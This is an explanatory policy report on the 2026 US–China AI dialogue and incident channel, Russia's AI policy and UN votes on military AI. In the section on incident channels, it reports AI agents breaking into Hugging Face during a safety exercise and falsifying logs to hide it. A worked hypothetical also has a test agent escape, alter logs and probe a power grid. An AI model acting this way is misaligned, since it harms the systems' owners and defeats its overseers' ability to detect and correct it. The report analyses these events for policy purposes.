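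Trump received Xi at the White House later that week, and on 26 September both governments published what they had agreed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) covers AI in three sentences, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes in full. The two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange by November, and set up a channel for incidents. The Chinese Foreign Ministry included the same points in an eight-point list. It also announced that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither government has explained how this separate arrangement would fit with the one on AI.

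Trump made clear the same day that he did not want to share much. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News. Because a warning without details is useless, a channel for incidents requires sharing some information.

Two days later, in a question to Guo Jiakun, a foreign journalist said that China had always wanted broad, multilateral rules on AI, while the new arrangement was narrow, dealt only with safety and warnings, and seemed to reflect American thinking. Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel and added that China was also willing to communicate through the dialogue with Washington, according to the Hong Kong news agency etnet. He did not dispute the journalist's description. China had accepted the American format, at least for this purpose, without giving up anything it was asking for elsewhere.

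### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November Bessent spoke at a New York dinner of the National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit that promotes contact between the two countries. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". At the same dinner, Ambassador Xie offered to widen cooperation in trade, technology and culture and asked both sides to manage their differences (ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026)).

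Testing was new on Bessent's list. He had talked about keeping models away from non-state actors in May and about warnings in September. Testing is also the item closest to something China asked for in its 2025 Action Plan. Neither side would have to limit a product to compare testing methods. But a good test for hacking or biological weapons itself contains dangerous knowledge, and it shows the other side what one's own models can do.

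Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the meeting lasted about an hour and continued over an unplanned lunch. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which gives the Chinese account, reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship.

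According to a fuller account in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, which matches the Chinese one on the other points, Trump proposed expanding cooperation on farm products, energy and AI. This differs considerably from his remarks in September. He may have changed his mind, or the Chinese officials who summarised the conversation may have overstated a polite remark. An American account would help to settle which, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that the White House had not published one by the following day.

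Instead, Bessent told the television channel CNBC in an interview on 20 November that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He added that "SI" should not be allowed to run major military operations on its own. Taken literally, this goes far beyond the 2024 pledge, which covered only nuclear weapons. UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關* reports that in the same interview he called the American companies' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

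The Chinese Foreign Ministry did not mention any military limits. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points this out and raises the question of what Bessent's rule would require, since a commander might approve an entire operation or every single strike. Xi may have agreed in the room and his officials may have preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have taken Xi's usual sentence about human control as a military promise. Until Beijing confirms the rule, it is safer to treat it as an American description of a conversation.

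### The two versions side by side

| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the talks (May) | Keep powerful models from non-state actors (Bessent, speaking to the press) | "Promote the development and improve the governance of AI" |
| Name of the talks (September) | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Their subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | "Risks and benefits related to AI" |
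| Next session | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Incident channel | "A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Military use (November) | Humans in any military decision (Bessent, on television) | No mention; AI should stay under human control |

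The two governments' written texts from September match almost word for word, except that they name the technology differently. Nearly all the claims that go further come from Bessent's spoken remarks, and no published Chinese statement repeats them. Only the dialogue, the channel and the date appear in both governments' texts, so only these can safely be treated as agreed.

A small change elsewhere in the American text suggests that the two teams worked on the September wording together. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described the relationship as based on "fairness and reciprocity". The September text used "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", the same wording as the Chinese readouts.

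The disagreement over the term "super intelligence" is milder than it looks. The White House stated that the leaders had agreed on the term, but Trump wrote only that Xi "seemed to like" it. Asked about this, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it "attaches importance" to the American position and that all parties could "seek consensus" as the technology develops, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The ministry neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account, and has continued to use *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

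The choice of words makes no practical difference for now, because the American text uses "SI" wherever the Chinese text uses "AI". It could matter in a more detailed agreement. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, so a lawyer could argue that an accident with an ordinary chatbot is not an "SI incident" and need not be reported.

### Where matters stood in early December

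UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next session but were still settling the agenda and participants. It is unclear whether the session took place. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a 24 November opinion article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still described the dialogue as due that month. This suggests that the Shenzhen summit did not count as the promised exchange, although several journalists had expected it to.

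There is also no sign that the incident channel is working. In his 10 November speech, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

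Trump and Xi should meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit, at Trump's golf resort in Miami. Neither government appears to have announced anything about AI for that meeting, which will probably focus mostly on chips and the truce. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Beijing now had to "negotiate night and day" before Miami to prevent further export controls (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

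### How an incident channel would work

The case for a channel grew much stronger in the summer of 2026, when AI agents began breaking into computers that nobody had told them to attack. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. They then falsified the logs to try to hide what they had done, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. Google, Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their agents hacked other companies' systems during safety tests, according to LB.ua.

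None of the known victims was Chinese. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* what would happen if the next victim were Chinese. He wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing had similarly warned in May that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for an attack.

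Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that to alert each other to serious AI incidents, each government would need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report them. The two governments would then need a common threshold for alerting each other. Each would also need technical staff on duty, perhaps in an AI safety institute or a new regulator.

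The threshold is the hardest of these to settle. Bessent puts it at an incident that threatens national security. Triolo expects a lower threshold and thinks an autonomous agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would probably meet it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

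These definitions would give different answers if, for example, the agents that entered Hugging Face had entered a similar company in Hangzhou. Triolo's definition would require a report, while Chan's would require one only if the agents did serious damage. Bessent's would depend on whether officials thought the company mattered to national security, and the two governments would very likely disagree about that. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would also count. The September text does not define an incident.

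A low threshold for using the line would give the two staffs practice, but the many messages would make a serious warning easier to miss. With a high threshold, the line would go unused until an emergency, when two offices that had never worked together would have to trust each other within hours. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and she thinks an incident involving nuclear command should quickly reach the two presidents. Her distinction is sensible, but in the first hours nobody may know which kind of incident has occurred.

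### A worked case

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased agent on hacking tasks. The agent escapes the test network and, some hours later, gets into the control system of a Chinese electricity company without anyone having ordered it to. The Chinese engineers see an intruder that comes from American cloud servers, has altered their logs and is exploring the machines that switch power on and off. An American intelligence service preparing for a war over Taiwan would leave much the same traces.

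In the United States, the company has to notice an incident before anyone else can act. After the Hugging Face break-in, it is not safe to assume that it will, since agents that falsify logs can mislead their developer as well as their victim. If the company does notice, it has to tell the government, and its lawyers may advise it to find out more first. Officials then have to decide whether the case meets the threshold and, if it does, whom to call. Bessent and He Lifeng lead the dialogue, but neither the Treasury nor a vice premier's office is an obvious place to call at night about a computer intrusion.

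The call's value as evidence would depend largely on its timing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese analysts would otherwise think an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. A government whose company had caused an accident might give warning before the victim noticed in 60 cases out of 100, while a government carrying out a secret attack might do so in only 5. An early warning would therefore lower the probability of a deliberate attack from 50% to about 8%. A call that came only after Chinese engineers had found the intruder would be weak evidence. A government might say "it was an accident" in perhaps 95 cases out of 100 if that were true and perhaps 80 if it were not, so the probability would fall only to about 46%.

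The channel is therefore most valuable early on, but the sender is least inclined to use it then, because the intrusion may still go undiscovered and a warning would be an embarrassing admission. The two governments could reduce the temptation to stay silent by agreeing that prompt notice counts in the sender's favour. For example, each could agree not to retaliate for an accident that the other reports within a day. They have not published any such commitment.

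The contents of the message are equally undecided. The Chinese engineers would want to know when the agent escaped, which addresses it works from, which passwords it has stolen and how to shut it out. Most of this is harmless to share, but a description of how the agent got in may expose a flaw that American power companies have not yet fixed, and an account of what it can do would reveal an unreleased model's abilities to its developer's rivals. China would also reveal sensitive information if it confirmed which of its systems the agent had reached. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protected such information.

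Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so an agent that breaks into an American hospital's computer systems may run on a Chinese model. An unknown person could have downloaded the model and be running it on rented computers in a third country. Beijing would know no more than Washington about who was responsible, and the Chinese developer could not switch the agent off. A channel through which governments answer for their own companies therefore suits closed models, which are mostly American.

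All the break-ins by AI agents that the companies reported in 2026 came from American laboratories. If the pattern continues, the United States will make most of the reports on the line it proposed. This is a modest reason to think that Washington meant the proposal seriously, unless its officials expected most of the reports to come from Beijing.

### What to expect of the talks

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, and that neither position encourages restraint. He still thinks the talks can help both governments understand the risks. Chan told The Straits Times that a grand bargain, or any arms control treaty for AI, was "very, very unlikely for the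 foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump can approve the talks because he is confident in the American lead. If Chan is right, a strong new Chinese model could damage the dialogue more than an accident would.

Remler warned about bargaining, telling the Los Angeles Times that the administration should approach AI diplomacy with "clear-eyed expectations". The newspaper describes a pattern in which Beijing presents itself as the weaker party and gets easier terms. Many in Washington believe this happened when China joined the World Trade Organization and again in cybersecurity negotiations under Barack Obama. The pattern is a good reason to be careful about a treaty that sets different limits for each side. It is a weaker objection to an incident channel, where both sides would presumably owe each other the same warnings and there is little to gain by seeming weak.

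The optimists also have modest expectations. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the "low-hanging fruit" was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought that even a modest agreement could support later ones. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, was encouraged that the September summit had produced contacts between working officials as well as the presidents, because such contacts can outlast a friendship between leaders. Abiri would like the dialogue to move on to what developers must do before they release a system, which is roughly what Bessent's remark about testing suggests.

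Wang's reason for hope is stronger for the trade boards than for AI. The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and a working group on agriculture was to follow, according to The Straits Times. The AI dialogue has two named leaders, one confirmed session and no announced technical staff. It also depends heavily on President Trump. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that Trump now has less room to keep his promises.

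A working channel would need two offices with telephone numbers, a page defining what to report, and a trial run with an invented incident. Setting it up would not require Congress, a treaty or much money. Either government could name its office tomorrow without giving up any advantage, so if neither has done so when the truce runs out in January, they are probably less interested in the channel than their statements suggest.

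## What Russia has said, joined and stayed out of

Russia takes no part in the US–China dialogue on AI. The best evidence of its government's views on AI risk is President Vladimir Putin's public remarks, usually made at AI Journey, an annual Moscow conference organised by Sberbank, now branded as Sber. One man's speeches are a narrow basis for judging a government, but ministries treat them as instructions, and several of his proposals have been included in plans and laws.

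### Putin on AI from 2017 to 2025

On 1 September 2017 Putin told pupils at an open lesson in Yaroslavl that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Newspapers, think tanks and the Pentagon quoted the line for almost a decade, according to Pogled.info's *Путин се отказа от прогнозата си от 2017 г* (2026), a Bulgarian commentary. They paid less attention to the rest of his answer, in which he said that nobody should have a monopoly on AI and that if Russia led, it would share the technology as it shares nuclear technology. His answer can be read as ambition or as worry about living under somebody else's rule, and his later speeches contain plenty of both.

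At AI Journey in 2020 he said that machines would come to control people to a considerable degree, but that people must ultimately control the machines (Banki.ru (2020)). He did not propose a way to ensure this. Chinese officials now say something similar about human control.

In 2023, some researchers were calling for a pause in AI development, and Putin rejected the idea. According to Gazeta.Ru (2023), he said that a ban was impossible, and that if Russia banned something, others would develop it elsewhere and Russia would fall behind. His second point is an argument only against one country stopping alone. It would not apply to a ban that every leading country kept, which Putin did not discuss.

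A year later he told the conference that more and more scientists expected AI to surpass people in key activities once it learned to reason. His main conclusion was that Russia should lead the world in creating and using AI. But he also invited foreign scientists to a joint session in Russia on where such powerful technology was heading, so that countries could respond in time to "emerging challenges and risks", according to a TASS summary on Mail.ru (2024). By November 2025 his emphasis had moved to independence. Vedomosti (2025), a business daily, reported that he called home-grown AI a matter of "state, technological and, I would say, value sovereignty".

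### What changed in autumn 2026

At AI Journey on 26 November 2026, Putin repeated his 2017 prediction and then revised it. He said the situation had changed dramatically and that owning the newest AI "no longer guarantees technological superiority or sustainable long-term development" (Pravda.ru (2026)). He added that a country that wants to lead must also reorganise its government, factories and social services so that people and autonomous systems work well together.

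This is convenient for a country that cannot afford the newest AI. Pogled.info points out that Russia has little capacity to make advanced chips. It concludes that the truth probably lies somewhere between a real change in the technology and an attempt by Moscow to redefine a contest in which it cannot outbid American companies, which seems right. In the same speech Putin said that frontier models were getting more expensive, that electricity and components were scarce, and that small, cheap models would soon do much of the routine work (Vzglyad (2026)). All of this may be true, but it is also what a country with few chips would choose to emphasise. He did not say that the race was dangerous or that anybody should slow down.

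His remarks about AI agents are more relevant to safety. He warned that agents "do not ask permission for every next step" and can act without a command and outside human attention and control. He asked for a list of actions that agents may not take without a person, and for insurance to cover the damage their errors cause. He also asked for protection of critical infrastructure, though without "excessive bans" (*IN BRIEF*, from the state news agency TASS). A rule against agents switching off part of a power grid on their own, for example, would help prevent some of the accidents that worry safety researchers elsewhere.

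However, the dangers Putin described in the speech were misuse and error. He called AI a more powerful instrument "in human hands" that could multiply people's mistakes or their malicious intent. His example was October 2026, which he said specialists call "black October" because of a surge in cyberattacks that used AI. He did not mention loss of control in the full sense, meaning an AI system that nobody can stop, although Xi had asked in July for measures against loss of control.

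Putin had also called for international rules that autumn. On 1 October he told the Valdai Club, a forum where he takes questions from foreign academics and journalists, that it would be "very good" to work out rules for AI in time and in the interests of all humanity (RT (2026)). He did not suggest who should write them or what they should forbid. Eight weeks later, at AI Journey, he said that Russians themselves "need to determine the requirements for safety, quality and behavior" for Russia's own models. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports that he justified this by citing the competence of Russian researchers.

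The two statements are compatible if the global rules cover how people use AI and each country decides alone how to build and test it. Russia could then sign a ban on AI-designed biological weapons but would refuse to let foreign experts examine Sber's GigaChat. The United States has also rejected international control of AI, so this refusal would not be unique to Russia. But the refusal would rule out the mutual recognition of safety tests that China proposed in 2025, at least for Russian models.

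### What "safety" means in Russian institutions

Like the Chinese *anquan*, the Russian word *bezopasnost* (безопасность) covers both safety and security. In Russian AI policy it usually means security.

Putin explained the fear behind this on 26 November. He said Russia must not be in a position where somebody abroad "presses a button" and everything stops working, which he said had already happened when foreign partners abandoned Russian enterprises. He considered it no less dangerous for foreigners to use software covertly in their own interests. He also worried that a model trained on foreign values "subtly" passes them on to millions of people. In this sense, a model could work exactly as its American or Chinese developer intended and still be unsafe.

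Russia's national AI strategy dates from October 2019 and runs to 2030. The government revised it in February 2024, adding requirements for sovereign generative models and computing power, according to Pogled.info, and Putin now wants to extend it to 2036. The strategy is mainly economic, and one of its targets is for AI to add more than 11 trillion roubles to the economy by 2030. In April 2026 Putin held a Kremlin meeting on linking AI to national defence, where he asked that Russian developers train their models without relying on foreign software libraries (www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026)).

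Russia's first AI law, which Putin signed in July 2026, is more specific. It applies to models with at least a billion parameters that can match or surpass people at intellectual tasks (RIA Novosti (2026)). Models of that size can run on a phone, so the threshold takes in nearly every modern language model and does not single out the dangerous ones. The law creates two privileged categories:

- A "sovereign" model comes from a Russian company that controls it at every stage and keeps it in Russian data centres.
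- A "national" model also comes from a Russian company but may contain foreign open-licence components.

Developers in both categories get state support and can train on government data, on terms that the cabinet must settle with the security authorities. In return, they must show that their models comply with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values". Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had earlier justified such a check by saying that GigaChat and ChatGPT have different ideas of good and bad (Tatar-inform, 2026).

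The law also contains ordinary safety duties. From 1 March 2027, developers must make their models secure, keep technical documentation, and set rules for operating and retiring them (Inc. Russia (2026)). The government may set further requirements to prevent risks in particular industries. The law could become useful regulation, but at present it is a framework, as Vladimir Korovkin of the Skolkovo business school told 76.ru (2026), and later decrees will determine what it requires in practice. TASS's *Russia's first AI law comes into force* (2026) reports that the law introduces general liability for violations, but Klerk.ru notes that it has no penalties of its own. The law also does not settle who is responsible for an AI system's mistakes or give anyone a right to a human decision. The duties that Klerk.ru lists do not include tests for hacking or biological-weapons ability.

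The voluntary code of ethics for AI that Sber, Yandex and other companies signed in October 2021 comes closer to the subject of the Bletchley summit. It recommends that developers cooperate to identify ways of building "strong" AI and to prevent the threats it may bring, and it would place the use of such AI under state control. It also has a heading on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that makes itself more capable, which was unusual for an industry code of that date. Signing the code did not require companies to stop or delay anything.

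Russia has no close equivalent of the British or American AI testing institutes. The nearest is probably a research consortium on the security of AI technologies, which the Academy of Cryptography and the Institute for System Programming helped found in 2024. Because its founders include cryptographers, it is a more natural place for work on protecting models from attackers than for work on controlling a model that misbehaves on its own.

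Sber, in contrast, is central to almost everything. It develops AI, has signed the ethics code and hosts AI Journey. At AI Journey in December 2024, Putin launched an alliance of national AI associations and development institutions from the BRICS countries (the group founded by Brazil, Russia, India and China) and other interested states. In May 2026, he announced another international alliance, of business leaders and scientists (*Putin announces international AI alliance* (2026)). Both alliances serve to find partners outside the West. Sber would be the obvious place to start for a foreign government that wanted to talk informally with Russia about testing models, but it would hardly be a neutral adviser on rules for its own products.

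### Where Russia takes part

| Forum | Who can take part | Russia's part |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Countries the host invites | Absent; did not sign |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | Countries the hosts invite | Not among the 27 countries behind the ministers' statement |
| Paris summit, 2025 | Countries the hosts invite | Not among the signatories of the closing statement |
| New Delhi summit, 2026 | Countries the host invites | Unconfirmed |
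| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Experts whom governments and organisations nominate | Not on the printed list of nominating countries |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, 2021 | All UNESCO members | Adopted it with the other members |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | All UN members | Part of the consensus that created them |
| BRICS leaders' statement on AI, 2025 | BRICS members | Joined it |
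| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), 2026 | Signatories of the agreement | Founding signatory |

The UN General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue without a vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. This means only that no country objected strongly enough to ask for a vote, so it is little evidence of how enthusiastic Russia was.

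Russia's reasons for joining WAICO are better documented. Putin backed China's proposal in talks with Xi in February 2026, and Maksut Shadayev, the digital development minister, signed the agreement in Shanghai in July. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said membership would help promote Russian products "on foreign markets" and that Russia wanted transparent rules for technologies that operate across borders (Interfax (2026)). An organisation that matches buyers with suppliers has an obvious appeal for a country with few customers in the West. Membership also fits Russia's broader partnership with China. In May, Xi and Putin signed a joint declaration on plans to cooperate in areas ranging from AI to the protection of tigers and pandas, according to Gulf Today (2026).

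### Russia's own UN resolution

On 24 November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the UN panel and the Dialogue. The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the text, and China, India and Brazil voted for it (72news.ru (2026)). The full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

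The draft opposes letting a few countries and companies monopolise AI, calls for wider access for developing nations, and excludes military uses (Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026)). Kommersant reports that it also says states should protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Most of this is similar to what Chinese officials say. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, had accused "some major powers" in September of trying to keep their lead through monopoly (CNews (2026)).

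Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said that Western countries had objected mainly to sharing technology and to development assistance, and were hiding behind "tricks" to delay decisions. That is only one side's account, and it can't be the whole explanation, since China's 2024 resolution on helping poorer countries with AI passed by consensus. The 57 weren't necessarily hostile to the panel either, because only two countries had voted against its members in February. It probably mattered that the sponsor was at war in Ukraine and had North Korea beside it.

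Russia won the vote, but 99 countries opposed the draft or abstained. China has been much better at attracting support for similar ideas.

### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a joint declaration. Pravda.ru's *What the four-point declaration by Putin, Xi and Trump really means* lists its four points, none of which concerns AI. The three countries support reform of the UN, plan to increase supplies of refined fuel, and want international courts to respect the immunity of state officials. The fourth point repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, but sets no date.

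Putin told reporters afterwards that the three had talked about it. He said everyone had broadly agreed to pay attention to some areas of AI use so as "not to allow any threats" to security (RT). Trump told NBC that he had discussed AI with Xi and that they had agreed guardrails were good, but this neither confirms nor contradicts Putin's account of the three-way meeting. Putin's statement is therefore the main evidence that the United States, China and Russia have discussed AI risk together at the highest level, and he did not specify which areas of AI use he meant.

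Even the points that made it into the declaration are weak. Putin acknowledged that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Leaving AI out was still a missed opportunity, because one more sentence under the nuclear point could have added Russia to the 2024 pledge by Biden and Xi on AI and nuclear weapons.

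The summit did leave openings for further talks. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials from the three countries would stay in contact, and Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism among the three (Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). If the nuclear dialogue begins, AI in command systems could be added to its agenda without a separate negotiation.

### Why Russia's role is small

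Russia's AI models are weak, which explains why Washington negotiates about frontier AI with Beijing and not Moscow. But this doesn't explain Russia's absence from the Bletchley summit, since Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the declaration there and none of them has a company near the frontier.

The table instead suggests that Russia was excluded. It was absent from the summits in Britain, South Korea and France, where the hosts chose the guests, but present at the UN and UNESCO, where member states don't need an invitation. All three hosts had imposed sanctions on Russia over the invasion of Ukraine. Russia might have declined to sign anyway, but its absence from Bletchley isn't evidence that it doesn't care about catastrophic risk.

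Sanctions and the war also help explain why Russian models are weak. Most Russian businesses cannot trade with the West, and the economy is barely a tenth the size of China's, according to The Korea Times. Tatar-inform reports that the large Russian models run on American chips brought in without the manufacturer's permission, a practice called "parallel import". This keeps existing models running but is a poor way to obtain the many thousands of matching chips needed for a frontier model.

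The effect of emigration is harder to judge. *The Kremlin* (2026), from the Indian think tank Gateway House, mentions a brain drain after the war began, as well as continued state funding for AI start-ups, and counts 38 Russian AI companies. Losing specialists presumably hurts a small research community more than a large one, but nobody can say how much of the gap emigration explains without figures for how many AI researchers left and what they worked on.

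Russia's preference for sovereignty explains less of its absence from international talks on AI safety than Putin's speeches suggest. China has the same preference, yet it attended the Bletchley summit, signed the declaration and now talks to Washington. Russia's AI law forbids restrictions on international cooperation in the field, according to Prime's *В России с 1 сентября вступили в силу положения о регулировании ИИ* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Putin offered foreign partners cooperation on AI that would preserve national sovereignty and protect data (Life.ru (2026)). The preference better predicts what Russia would refuse if it joined the talks, above all foreign inspection of its models.

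Exclusion best explains Russia's absence from the early summits, while its absence from the most important talks is best explained by its weakness. If the war ended and the invitations resumed, Russia could soon return to the summits, but its weakness would take longer to change.

### How much Russia matters

Many people think Russia matters little for frontier AI but a great deal for nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and decisions at the UN. They are right about frontier AI for now, since no Russian company could undercut an agreement between the United States and China.

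This may not last. If Sber's head, Herman Gref, has estimated Russia's lag correctly, any dangerous ability that appears in an American laboratory will reach Russia about a year later, or two years later if the real gap is twice as long. Russian users can also download Chinese open-weight models, which the new law does not ban. A US–China agreement to keep some ability out of criminals' hands would therefore delay its spread to them, but eventually the two governments would need Russia to apply a similar rule or would have to find a way to keep the models out.

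The common view is plainly correct on nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 warheads each, while China has a little over 600, according to Kang. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. A promise by Washington and Beijing to keep AI out of launch decisions would not cover Russia, which has one of the two largest arsenals and warning systems that are used mainly to detect American missiles. Russia also objects to new limits on military AI. In 2024, Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against a UN committee text on the subject.

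In cybersecurity, Russia matters as a possible victim as well as a possible attacker. Russia is at war with a country that has bombed its data centres, and its president already warns of foreigners pressing a button. If an American AI agent escaped during a test, as several did in 2026, and got into a Russian power company, Russian officials would have good reason to suspect an attack. The incident channel would not help, because it connects only Washington and Beijing. Extending it to Moscow would be politically hard during the war, which is also when an accidental intrusion is most likely to look deliberate.

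Russia's importance at the UN depends on which body is deciding. The General Assembly decides by majority or consensus, and Russia has one of its 193 votes. Russia can win the support of 79 countries for a text of its own, but it could not stop the 2024 text on military AI, which 165 countries supported. In the Security Council, it has a veto. If governments wanted the Council to enforce an AI agreement, for example by sanctioning a country that trained a forbidden model, Russia alone could block the decision, even if its own models were far behind.

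## Votes and pledges on military AI

The United States, China and Russia vote on the same UN resolutions about military AI every year, which makes their positions easier to compare than their speeches do. The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on drafts in October or November, and the full Assembly usually votes again in December. The resolutions are not binding, and no country can veto them.

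### How the three governments voted

Most of the texts concern autonomous weapons, often called "killer robots", which select and attack targets based on sensor data without further human input. The Netherlands and South Korea have sponsored a separate resolution on other military uses of AI since 2024, and in 2025 Mexico proposed one on AI in nuclear command and control.

The counts below come from the United Nations for 2023 (*First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*), 2024 (*Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*) and 2025 (*General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). The 2026 count comes from The Straits Times (*Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*).

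| Text | For–against–abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (committee) | 164–5–8 | For | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI, 2024 (committee) | 165–2–6 | For | For | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 (Assembly) | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI, 2025 (Assembly) | 167–5–5 | Against | For | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 (Assembly) | 118–9–44 | Against | Not against | Against |
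| Autonomous weapons, 2026 (committee) | 163–5–9 | Against | Abstained | Against |

The UN's releases on the military AI votes list the countries that voted no or abstained. China is not listed, so it voted yes unless it was absent. The release on the nuclear command vote lists only the nine countries that voted no. China is not among them, but it could have voted yes, abstained or been absent.

The United States changed its position. Its delegation feared a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution did little more than urge governments to deal with the risks and arrange a three-day exchange of views, so the American objection must have been to what might follow from that meeting. The exchange took place in Geneva in June 2026 and was the first such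 gathering under the UN (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

China votes for the general text on military AI but abstains on the one about autonomous weapons. In November 2025, China published a white paper on arms control that called for keeping weapons under human control and avoiding an AI arms race, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Four days later, China again abstained on the autonomous weapons text. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

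The October 2026 vote matters more than its total suggests because the text had become stronger. The 2025 version asked governments to finish preparing the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", while the 2026 version called for negotiations. Support in the committee still grew, from 156 votes (Stop Killer Robots, 2025) to 163. None of the three governments changed its vote, although the stronger text gave China a fairly good excuse to vote no.

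### How consensus works in Geneva

Votes in New York cannot launch a treaty within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the body that handles autonomous weapons. This 1980 treaty limits weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and in September 2026 their experts agreed on a text. Campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

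A review conference in November 2026 had to decide what to do with the text. More than 100 states wanted new law, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this group and proposed negotiating a treaty within a year.

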